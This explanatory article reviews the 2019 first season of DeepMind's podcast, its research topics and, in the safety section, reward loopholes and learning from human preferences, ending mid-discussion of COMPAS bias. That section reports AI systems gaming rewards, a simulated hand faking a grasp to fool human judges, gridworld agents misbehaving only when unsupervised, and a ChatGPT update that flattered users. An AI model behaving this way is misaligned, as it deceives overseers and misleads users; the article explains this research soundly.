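# DeepMind: The Podcast, Season 1 (2019)

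## What is the first season, and how and why was it made?

*DeepMind: The Podcast* is a series about artificial intelligence (AI) research from the London laboratory DeepMind. Its first season has a trailer and eight episodes, released between 20 August and 17 September 2019, and lasts about four hours. The mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry presents every episode. She tours the company's offices, interviews its researchers and explains their work to listeners with no technical background.

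### DeepMind and Hannah Fry in 2019

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought the company in 2014. By 2019 DeepMind was known to the public mostly for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. More than 200 million people watched, according to *The Podcast* (2019), the web pages DeepMind published alongside the episodes.

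A few technical terms come up throughout the season. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns from data by adjusting the strength of each connection. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward, such as points in a video game. AlphaGo used both. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks humans can. None existed in 2019, and building one was DeepMind's long-term goal.

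Fry came to the series as an outsider with some knowledge of the subject. According to her biography in Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, she taught the mathematics of cities at University College London and regularly hosts BBC programmes and podcasts. A year before the season, she published *Hello World*, a book for general readers about what happens when courts, hospitals and carmakers hand decisions to algorithms. DeepMind put the book on the reading list for the season's ethics episode.

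### Why DeepMind made a podcast

The podcast grew out of questions that people kept asking DeepMind's staff at science festivals, talks and workshops about what AI is, what it is good for, whether it is safe and how they could get involved. DeepMind could not meet everyone who was curious, so it made the podcast to reach the rest, as Fildes and Christie (2019) explained in *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast* on 16 August, four days before the first episodes. They and their colleagues had spent the previous twelve months choosing topics with Fry.

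Fildes and Christie explain in their post that they chose audio because it leaves room for nuance and lets listeners hear researchers directly. Good podcasts about AI already existed, but many of them served a technical audience, and the two thought there might be demand for something more accessible. They also saw that plenty of people were discussing the promise and dangers of AI, but surprisingly few were describing how the research gets done, so they took "what AI researchers actually do all day" as their starting point.

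That decision explains much of the season's balance of topics. Judging by the episode descriptions, one of the eight episodes is mainly about the social effects of AI, and the robotics episode deals partly with safety. Most of the rest covers the problems DeepMind's teams chose to research, the systems they built and how those systems learn. Fildes and Christie admitted that some of the stories, especially AlphaGo's, would be familiar to some listeners, and said the team had worked to add new material. Many of the guests had never spoken publicly about their work before.

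DeepMind had not planned a second season at this point. In the post, the company said it did not know whether it should make more, asked for feedback and gave an email address.

### Production

DeepMind commissioned the series, and Whistledown Productions, a British audio company, made it. Whistledown's *DeepMind: The Podcast* lists Google, DeepMind's owner, as the client. David Prest edited the season, Louisa Field was senior producer, and Amy Racs and Dan Hardoon were producers.

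Lucinda Mason-Brown handled binaural sound, a less common credit for a talk podcast. Binaural recording uses two microphones spaced like human ears, so a listener with headphones hears each sound as coming from a particular direction. It suits a series in which the presenter walks through a robotics laboratory and a headquarters building.

The other is the music, which Eleni Shaw composed "with help from Sander Dieleman and WaveNet". Dieleman is a DeepMind researcher, and WaveNet is a neural network that DeepMind released in 2016. It generates a raw audio waveform one sample at a time, with thousands of samples for each second of sound, and predicts each sample from the ones before it. It can produce speech or something like music, depending on which it was trained on. Google later used WaveNet's voices in almost all its services, including for Google Maps directions, according to Intel's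 *How Google DeepMind Turns AI Research into Application*. It is unclear from the credit how much of the podcast's score came from WaveNet.

### The eight episodes

| No. | Title | Date (2019) | Length (min:s) | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI and neuroscience: The virtuous circle | 20 August | 34:02 | Demis Hassabis, Matt Botvinick, Jess Hamrick, Greg Wayne, Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| 2 | Go to Zero | 20 August | 25:40 | Demis Hassabis, David Silver, Matt Botvinick, Matthew Sadler*, Natasha Regan* |
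| 3 | Life is like a game | 20 August | 26:52 | Max Jaderberg, Raia Hadsell, David Silver, Oriol Vinyals, Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| 4 | AI, Robot | 20 August | 32:33 | Jackie Kay, Murray Shanahan, Victoria Krakovna, Raia Hadsell, Jan Leike |
| 5 | Out of the lab | 27 August | 31:22 | Pearse Keane*, Sandy Nelson, Sims Witherspoon |
| 6 | AI for everyone | 3 September | 29:22 | Verity Harding, Lila Ibrahim, William Isaac, Silvia Chiappa |
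| 7 | Towards the future | 10 September | 26:09 | Koray Kavukcuoglu, Trevor Back, Raia Hadsell, Murray Shanahan, Demis Hassabis |
| 8 | Demis Hassabis: The interview | 17 September | 36:58 | Demis Hassabis |

*\* Not presented as DeepMind staff.*

The dates and lengths come from the podcast's feed, the file that podcast apps check for new episodes, as reproduced in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of Google DeepMind*. The first four episodes, which total almost two hours, came out on the same day, and the other four followed weekly.

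DeepMind's own web pages differ from the feed, dating the first four episodes one day apart from 17 to 20 August. The feed is probably right about when people could listen. The podcast host Audioboom lists both DeepMind's *Life is like a game* (2019) and DeepMind's *AI, Robot* (2019) at 9:30 a.m. on 20 August, which fits a joint release but not a daily one. Audioboom dates the trailer (DeepMind, 2019) to 15 August, the day before the launch post.

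### Who gets to speak

The show notes name 23 guests, 20 of whom worked for DeepMind. Hassabis appears in four episodes. Kavukcuoglu, then the director of research, and Hadsell, a research scientist, appear in three each. In six of the eight episodes, every guest is a DeepMind employee.

The other three guests all had some connection with the company's work. Sadler, a chess grandmaster, and Regan, a women's international master, had written *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess, Go and shogi program. Hassabis wrote an introduction for it and gave them an interview, as DeepMind mentions in the notes to the final episode. Keane is a consultant ophthalmologist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which was DeepMind's partner in research on eye disease. None of the three was there to assess DeepMind, but they had relevant expertise. Sadler and Regan could judge AlphaZero's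 chess better than most of the people who built it, and Keane knew what an overloaded eye clinic looks like.

DeepMind commissioned the series about itself, chose the topics and supplied nearly all the speakers. Fildes and Christie explained that working with their own staff made it easier to record interviews and test ideas. They acknowledged that many organisations work on AI and invited listeners to tell them if the series should look beyond DeepMind.

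The explanation is believable, because a series about researchers' daily work needs access to researchers, and an independent journalist might well have struggled to get twenty of them, many with no experience of talking to the public. But easier access doesn't make up for the lack of an outside view. When a DeepMind scientist describes a DeepMind result as important, most episodes include nobody else who could say whether the rest of the field agreed.

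The reading lists partly fill the gap. Each episode has one, and DeepMind compiled them partly from the work of other laboratories and organisations. The video games list includes a project on the game Dota 2 by OpenAI, a rival laboratory. The robotics list has the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and material on the risks of AI from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The ethics list is the most critical in tone. It includes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into machine bias in criminal sentencing, and a spoken-word piece by Joy Buolamwini about AI systems that fail to recognise prominent black women.

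Still, these are criticisms of AI in general or of other people's systems. Judging by their titles, none of the listed items is a critique of DeepMind, and the list for the closing interview consists mostly of Hassabis's own talks and press interviews. Listeners also had to look the material up themselves, and most probably did not. The season is best treated as a good source on how DeepMind's researchers understood and explained their work in 2019, but a weak one on how well that work was going compared with anyone else's.

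### Reception

The most detailed response is *Diving into the DeepMind podcast*, an October 2019 blog review from the American Mathematical Society. In it, the mathematician Vanessa Rivera-Quinones most enjoyed the many analogies connecting AI to human experience and other fields, and also valued the reading lists. Her three favourite episodes were on neuroscience, applications outside the laboratory and ethics, and she concluded that the series was "a great way to make AI research more accessible". The review is friendly and mostly summary. It is limited evidence that the explanations worked for beginners, because Rivera-Quinones had looked forward to the launch and, with a doctorate in mathematics, was not quite DeepMind's intended listener.

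DeepMind says Apple Podcasts selected the season as "New and Noteworthy". It has also described the season as "award-nominated" without naming the award, which may refer to the British Podcast Awards. RadioToday's *Nominations revealed for British Podcast Awards 2020* (2020) lists "Whistledown Productions for DeepMind" on the shortlist for Best Branded Podcast, alongside podcasts from Penguin, Rough Guides and the charity Marie Curie. The category is a fair description of the season, which judges in the podcast industry thought was a good example of a programme that an organisation pays for to present itself.

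### What came after

Fildes, Yousif and colleagues announced DeepMind's second season on 25 January 2022 in *DeepMind: The Podcast returns for Season 2*. It has nine episodes and draws on more than 30 interviews. Fry returned as presenter and Whistledown as producer. Legg, who was not on the first season's guest lists, had an episode about AGI. Outside guests were still mostly people who used DeepMind's work or collaborated on it. They included scientists from the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit that develops medicines, in the episode about protein structures. The second season won more prizes than the first, including one for branded podcasts at the Lovie Awards, a European competition for work on the internet (Lovie Awards, *DeepMind*, 2022).

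In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the podcast became *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*. The 2019 episodes are edited documentaries of about half an hour that cut between several voices and places. Since the podcast returned on 14 August 2024, its episodes have been filmed conversations, usually with a single guest. The first of these, with Hassabis, lasts almost 50 minutes according to MyPodcastData, longer than any first-season episode.

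Several guests from 2019 have returned for these longer interviews. Play Podcasts' listing for *Google DeepMind* includes episodes with Wayne, Vinyals, Silver, Shanahan and Jaderberg, who by 2025 was speaking for the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu returned on 19 November 2026 to talk to Fry about Google's Gemini models and the path to AGI. In the newest episode listed by the podcast app Moon FM, dated 24 November 2026, Fry talks to the neuroscience researchers Maria Eckstein and Kim Stachenfeld about using AI to understand the brain, the subject that opened the series in 2019.

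## How does the season explain the research, from the brain to protein folding?

The season's research episodes begin with the brain, then cover board games, video games, robots and practical uses. Many of the explanations are analogies, so the researchers' papers and blog posts are the best sources for how each system works and for its measured results.

### Brains, dogs and Atari games

In the first episode, Fry meets DeepMind's neuroscience team and learns "how our brains are like birds' wings", according to DeepMind's *AI and neuroscience* (2019). The neuroscientist David Marr made this comparison in 1982, when he wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Aircraft engineers needed to know how a wing produces lift, and could ignore the feathers. DeepMind's researchers likewise wanted to understand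 the brain's general methods of learning and remembering, not to copy its cells.

Fry also compares training a dog with training an AI agent. A dog that gets a treat for sitting becomes more likely to sit. Many reinforcement learning programs do something similar with numbers. They keep an estimate, V, of how much reward to expect from each situation, and correct it when things turn out better or worse than expected. The size of the correction depends on the prediction error, δ:

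δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, V(s) is its estimate for the previous situation, and V(s′) is its estimate for the new one. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. An unexpected treat makes δ positive, and an expected treat that doesn't arrive makes it negative.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like δ. The cells fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, stop responding to the juice when a signal predicts it, and go quiet if the predicted juice doesn't come.

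In the episode, Botvinick uses memory as an example. Brain activity suggests that people learn partly by replaying memories, and a similar idea helps programs play Atari games such as Space Invaders, as Rivera-Quinones recounts in her American Mathematical Society review. The best-known of these programs is DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2015. DQN received only the screen image and the score. It stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a network that learns from them in order tends to become unstable.

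DQN reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score in 29 of 49 games, and beat the tester at Space Invaders. It scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Random trial and error almost never gets that far, so DQN had nothing to learn from, a problem robots also face.

The episode also discusses why the things people find easiest are often the hardest for machines. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a very short time, so people don't notice how hard the older skills are.

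How much AI owes to neuroscience is debatable. In *AI and Neuroscience*, the blog post that gave the episode its title, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) argued that people often overlook neuroscience's contribution. That contribution has probably shrunk since then, because large language models came mostly from engineering and scale. In *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Stachenfeld, who works at Google DeepMind and Columbia University, said that AI was no longer really inspired by neuroscience.

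AI research has also informed neuroscience. In January 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard reported that individual dopamine cells in mice differ in how optimistic their predictions are, as a recent reinforcement learning algorithm had led them to expect. By November 2026, the podcast described the old relationship between the two fields as "flipped on its head" in Google DeepMind's *The brain helped us build AI. Now AI is explaining the brain* (2026).

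### Go and chess

The second episode is about AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, and features David Silver, who led the research on both. Go is hard for computers because a player typically has about 250 legal moves each turn, a game lasts about 150 moves, and nobody had found a simple formula for judging who is ahead.

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to make the search manageable, as Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues explained in *Nature* in 2016. A policy network suggested promising moves. It first learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million positions, correctly predicting their next move 57% of the time, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A value network learned from those self-play games to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

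During a match, AlphaGo explored possible continuations thousands of times before each move. At every step of a continuation it picked the move with the highest total of two numbers:

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result so far of continuations through that move, P is the policy network's score for the move, N is roughly how many times the search has already tried it, and c sets the balance. The search tries moves with a high P early. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on Q. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most.

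DeepMind's *Go to Zero* (2019) wrongly describes the March 2016 match against Lee Sedol as the first time a program defeated a professional Go player, and DeepMind repeated the error in a later YouTube description of the episode. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional, 5–0 in October 2015. Silver and colleagues presented that match in their paper as the first such win. The March match was new because of the strength of the opponent. Lee had won 18 world titles, and AlphaGo beat him 4–1.

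Silver called AlphaGo "truly creative" because he defines creativity as something that takes people out of their expected patterns of behaviour. The usual example is move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo estimated a human would play about one time in 10,000. Being unexpected isn't enough to make a move creative, since a random move is also unexpected. But professionals who first thought move 37 was a mistake came to admire it, and AlphaGo won the game. The claim is reasonable by Silver's definition, though it doesn't settle whether AlphaGo understood what it was doing in anything like the way a human player does.

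AlphaZero learned without human games. It started with the rules and a single network that made random choices, then played against itself. After each game, it adjusted the network to predict the winner better and to suggest the moves its search had favored. The search always chose somewhat better moves than the network alone, so the network kept getting better moves to imitate, and its improvement made the search better too.

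In *Science* in December 2018, Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues reported a 1,000-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its nine-hour training time is a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating games during that time.

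Critics had complained that Stockfish played with poor settings in an earlier version of the result, and the match reported in *Science* addressed most of their complaints. More convincing evidence came from outside DeepMind, where volunteers used the published method to build an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, that beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer championship in 2019. Stockfish's developers added a neural network the next year. DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to mathematics in AlphaProof, which helped solve enough problems for a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

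### StarCraft II and Capture the Flag

In the third episode, Fry plays StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Her guide is Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind scientist and former professional player. Players may make up to 800 clicks a minute, according to DeepMind. Unlike in Go, they can't see most of what the opponent is doing, and a decision in the first minute may only prove useful much later.

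AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, first learned by imitating recordings of human games. Self-play alone works badly in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains only against its latest self may forget how to beat an older strategy. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents. Some tried to beat all the others, while some mainly looked for weaknesses in the leading agents, which then had to fix them. In the January 2019 version, each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days.

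That version beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. The matches used one map and one of the game's three races, and AlphaStar could see the whole visible part of the map at once. Komincz beat a version that had to move the camera as humans do. In the episode's notes, DeepMind mentions only a victory over a top professional.

AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, but critics also pointed out that it could act in very fast and precise bursts during battles. Vinyals and colleagues addressed much of this criticism in a *Nature* paper published six weeks after the season ended. With a camera view and tighter limits on its actions, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, using all three races. This is the stronger result, although it still left AlphaStar below the very best humans.

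The episode's other game is Capture the Flag, in which teams try to take a flag from the opponents' base and carry it back to their own. Max Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena, and published the results in *Science* in May 2019. Each agent played about 450,000 games, with changing teammates and maps, and saw only the pixels on its screen. Wins are too rare for an agent to learn from them quickly, so each agent also had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. Weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones, with small random changes to those rewards.

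The agents won more often than strong human players, and learned to follow teammates and wait in the enemy base without being programmed to. Even after 12 hours of practice, two professional games testers could beat a pair of agents in only a quarter of games. This was a good demonstration of cooperation, but only in one game. DeepMind's more recent game-playing agents are designed to play many games. SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses a Gemini model to follow instructions in a variety of 3D games.

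### Robot arms and plastic bricks

In episode 4, Fry visits the robotics laboratory, where robot arms are learning to pick up plastic bricks, a task that people find easy. DeepMind describes the reality of robotics as "more prosaic" than science fiction.

Learning from scratch is slow on real hardware because a robot can't practice faster than real time. AlphaStar got 200 years of practice in two weeks because many copies of the game ran at once. One robot arm would need the full 200 years, and somebody would have to repair it and put the bricks back. In 2018, Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google used seven robots over four months to collect 580,000 attempts at grasping objects. The system they trained then picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. That is an excellent success rate, but it took a lot of work to teach a single skill.

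The other difficulty is that rewards can be too rare to learn from. If an arm earns a reward only when a brick is in the box, random movements will almost never earn one, just as DQN almost never reached the first points in Montezuma's Revenge. The episode's reading list includes DeepMind's proposed solution, which Martin Riedmiller and colleagues published in 2018. Their program also practised simpler tasks, such as touching a brick or moving it, and learned when to practise each one. It used all its experience from each task as training data for the others. In simulation, it learned to tidy objects into a box, but on a real arm it learned the simpler task of picking up a block and putting it down somewhere else.

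In *Let's get physical*, an episode of the second season, Fry returned to the laboratory and asked why so many robot demonstrations elsewhere were "faking it". Since then, researchers have largely moved away from having robots learn everything from scratch. DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, released in March 2025, starts from a large model that can already interpret images and language, and is trained further to produce movements. It can fold origami or pack a lunchbox, but it needed thousands of human demonstrations for such delicate tasks. By then, robots had become much better at following instructions and handling unfamiliar objects, but getting them to work reliably in an ordinary home was still a research problem.

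### Eye scans at Moorfields

Episode 5 moves from games and bricks to uses of AI outside the laboratory. DeepMind's *Out of the lab* (2019) describes systems that could save the sight of thousands and obstacles to using AI "effectively, safely and fairly".

Pearse Keane had too many patients at Moorfields. Clinics were taking more and more 3D eye scans, and specialists had to find the urgent cases among them, including a form of macular degeneration that can quickly destroy central vision. DeepMind and Moorfields built a two-stage system, which Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. The first network turned a scan into a map of the eye's tissues, with the signs of disease marked. The second used the map to estimate the probabilities of several diagnoses and recommend how urgently a specialist should see the patient. A doctor could check the map to see what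 the recommendation was based on.

On scans from 997 patients, the system chose the wrong level of urgency 5.5% of the time. Using only the scans, the two best of eight human experts were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time. The experts did better when they also had the patient's notes and a photograph of the eye, as they normally would, and the best of them then matched the system. In its later YouTube description of *Out of the lab (incl. AlphaFold)*, DeepMind quotes Keane calling the results "jaw-dropping", which is enthusiastic but not unreasonable.

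The paper also reports that the error rate jumped to 46.6% when the team tried scans from another manufacturer's machine. Retraining the first network with some scans from the new machine brought it down to 3.4%. The two-stage design made that fix fairly easy, but a hospital that hadn't tested for the problem could have harmed patients. The system also needed trials and regulatory approval before routine use. DeepMind's health team moved to Google in September 2019, and in 2023 Keane's group published RETFound, a more general model trained on 1.6 million eye images.

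### Protein folding

Sandy Nelson, a product manager in DeepMind's science programme, introduces the protein-folding work that became the company's most important scientific result. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a chain's sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment can take months or years. Rivera-Quinones says in the episode that a protein could fold in about 10^300 ways, too many for any computer to try.

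AlphaFold's input was the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, which contain clues about the protein's shape. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein. A mutation at position 20 may spoil the fit unless position 75 changes too, so the two tend to change together as the protein evolves. Two positions that vary together across many species are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

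The 2018 system's neural network used these clues to predict the distance between every pair of amino acids. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs. For each pair, the network gave a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Many earlier methods predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact. Distances give more information about the shape, and the spread of the probabilities shows how certain each prediction is. The network also predicted the angles at which the chain bends.

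A second step turned the predictions into a shape. In simplified form, AlphaFold gave every possible shape a score:

score = −Σ log P(dᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between amino acids i and j in that shape, P is the probability the network gave to that distance, and Σ means adding up over all the pairs. A shape that fits the predictions well has a low score. The full version also had terms for the angles and for atoms that come too close together. AlphaFold started with a rough shape and repeatedly adjusted its angles in whatever direction lowered the score, so it didn't have to search through 10^300 possibilities. It repeated this process from many starting points and kept the best result.

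DeepMind tested AlphaFold at CASP13, the 2018 round of a competition held every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins and predict their shapes, which laboratories have found but not yet published. In the hardest category, no similar known structure is available as a template. Andrew Senior and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2020 that AlphaFold produced high-accuracy shapes for 24 of the 43 protein domains (sections that fold as a unit) in this category, compared with 14 for the next best method. High accuracy meant a score of at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and anything above 0.5 usually has the right overall fold.

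*The Guardian* used a different comparison, reporting that AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 domains and the second-placed team for only three. This makes the lead look much bigger, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. The number of domains on which each team reached the 0.7 mark, 24 against 14, is a better guide to how useful the predictions were. AlphaFold missed that mark on the other 19. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who also worked on the problem, judged after the competition that the field had made about two rounds' worth of progress in one. He also pointed out that AlphaFold built on ideas from academic groups.

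The 2019 episode is therefore about a promising system that came before the one that made AlphaFold famous. This is easy to miss now, because DeepMind's later YouTube description adds AlphaFold's name to the episode's title and calls AlphaFold a "once-in-a-generation advance". The 2019 notes mention only systems that could "help us solve" the problem.

The larger advance was AlphaFold 2, a redesigned system that predicts atom positions directly. At the next competition, in November 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results. Isomorphic Labs' *A breakthrough unfolds* (2022), a page from the company that grew out of this work, dates the breakthrough to December 2019, a year too early. It also says AlphaFold solved the protein-folding problem. That is fair if the problem is to predict the final shape of a single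 protein, but AlphaFold does not explain how a chain physically folds.

By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing new proteins. Drug development is taking longer. In a later episode of *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, Jumper noted that finding one protein structure costs about $100,000 and developing a drug costs about a billion dollars, so finding structures can't be the only difficulty.

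In the show's March 2026 episode on ten years of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind traced its protein-folding work back to the Go match. This is partly true, since AlphaGo gave DeepMind money, confidence and experience with large neural networks. But the 2018 AlphaFold, like the eye-scan system, learned from examples that human experts had spent years producing, rather than by playing against itself or collecting rewards.

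### Cooling data centres

Sims Witherspoon's project was to cut the energy that Google's data centres use for cooling. A cooling plant has many pumps, fans and chillers that affect one another, and the best settings change with the weather and the computing load. DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how a change in settings would affect energy use. In 2016 the company reported that following the networks' recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling at one site by up to 40%. Total energy use fell by a far smaller percentage, because cooling is only part of what a data centre consumes.

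By 2018 the system was adjusting the equipment on its own every five minutes and saving about 30% on average. The obstacle was safety, because an overheated data centre can fail. DeepMind had the system discard low-confidence actions, a separate local controller checked each instruction against fixed limits, and human operators could take over at any time.

Rivera-Quinones, summarising the episode, writes that data centres use 3% of the world's energy, which is too high. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity in 2018, and electricity is only part of all energy. The International Energy Agency's estimate for 2024 was about 1.5% of electricity. DeepMind's energy savings were also smaller outside Google's buildings. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported savings of about 9% and 13% from a similar system at two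 commercial sites.

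## What does the season say about AI safety and ethics?

The season deals with safety and ethics in three places. The robotics episode includes Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid causing harm. Episode 6 is about fairness and the effects of AI on society. In the final interview, Fry asks Hassabis about misuse, public trust and DeepMind's influence on the rest of the industry.

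### Rewards with loopholes

Reinforcement learning depends on a reward function, the rule that scores a program's behaviour. The program learns to do whatever scores well, even if its designers don't want the result. Leike said the aim of safety research is for AI to do "something we actually wanted, not just what we said we wanted", a line DeepMind later used to promote the robotics episode.

DeepMind had already produced a good example in 2017, when Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one plastic brick on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). To make rewards less rare, the team added smaller ones for partial progress, giving 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1 for a finished stack. In one version the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the team had calculated the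 lifting reward from the wrong point on the brick.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward as the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm isn't touching the brick. Suppose the bricks are 5 cm tall. When the red brick stands on the table, its bottom face is at 0 cm. Stacking it on the blue brick raises that face to 5 cm, but so does turning the red brick upside down, which is much easier. A better rule would also require the red brick to be the right way up and directly above the blue one, but the designer has to think of those conditions in advance.

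With another reward function, the arm learned to lift the brick and keep holding it, because letting go would have ended the lifting reward before the stacking reward arrived. The team's final version stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

A flipped brick does no harm, and engineers can fix the reward once they notice. Krakovna and colleagues were more worried about what happens as programs improve. A weak learning algorithm may never find a loophole that a strong one finds quickly, so better algorithms need more carefully written rewards. By April 2020 the researchers had collected about 60 examples of programs exploiting loopholes, including a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The list is good evidence that loopholes are easy to create, but it can't show how common they are, because nobody counted the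 projects in which the reward worked as planned.

In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), an interview published three months after the season, Leike compared the boat's behaviour with AlphaGo's move 37. Both were unexpected, but only the move served the designers' goal. Banning surprising behaviour wouldn't solve the problem, because it would have blocked move 37 as well.

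Leike and Krakovna had also helped to build the small test puzzles in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which were published for other researchers to use. Each puzzle has a reward that the program can see and a hidden score for how well it really behaves. In one, a shortcut brings a penalty only while a supervisor is present. The programs DeepMind tested learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away, which earned them the full reward but a poor hidden score.

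### Learning from people's choices

In the robotics episode's notes, DeepMind recommends two posts, one of its own and one from OpenAI, about a method that avoids writing the reward by hand. The two companies developed the method together, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail.

A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The program then trains on the reward model's scores, and people compare clips of its new behaviour while it learns. If R(A) is the total reward the model gives to clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is:

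P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 50% if the two clips' totals are equal and about 73% if clip A's total is higher by 1. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

People needed to judge less than 1% of the program's experience. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, but the program never got past the first level of Q*bert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900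 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone having to define a backflip mathematically. The researchers gave that feedback themselves, so this doesn't show whether an ordinary user could do the same.

Leike's main argument for the method was that judging behaviour is usually easier than producing it. Most people can recognise a backflip even if they can't do one. The argument is weaker when the judge can be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Leike described an Atari program that kept earning reward for shots that seemed about to hit a spider and then missed. More feedback during training can close a loophole like that if somebody notices it.

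This was probably the most important research referenced in the season's safety material. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and people preferred its answers to those of an ordinary language model more than 100 times larger. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* also lists human preference data among the training material. The method has loopholes too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. It partly blamed a new reward based on thumbs-up ratings, which users sometimes gave to answers that they liked but that weren't good.

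### Bias in courtrooms and face analysis

Episode 6, DeepMind's *AI for everyone* (2019), turns to systems that already affected people's lives. Its guests are Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's Ethics & Society team; Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer; and the research scientists William Isaac and Silvia Chiappa. The YouTube description includes Ibrahim's view that ethics means something different now that technology is "in everybody's hands". The description also has a tag for criminal justice, which is the subject of the best-known case on the reading list.

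That case is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of committing another crime. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among people who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
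| Rated low risk, among people who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the top two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, pointed to the bottom row, where a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe argued that a fair score should do this.

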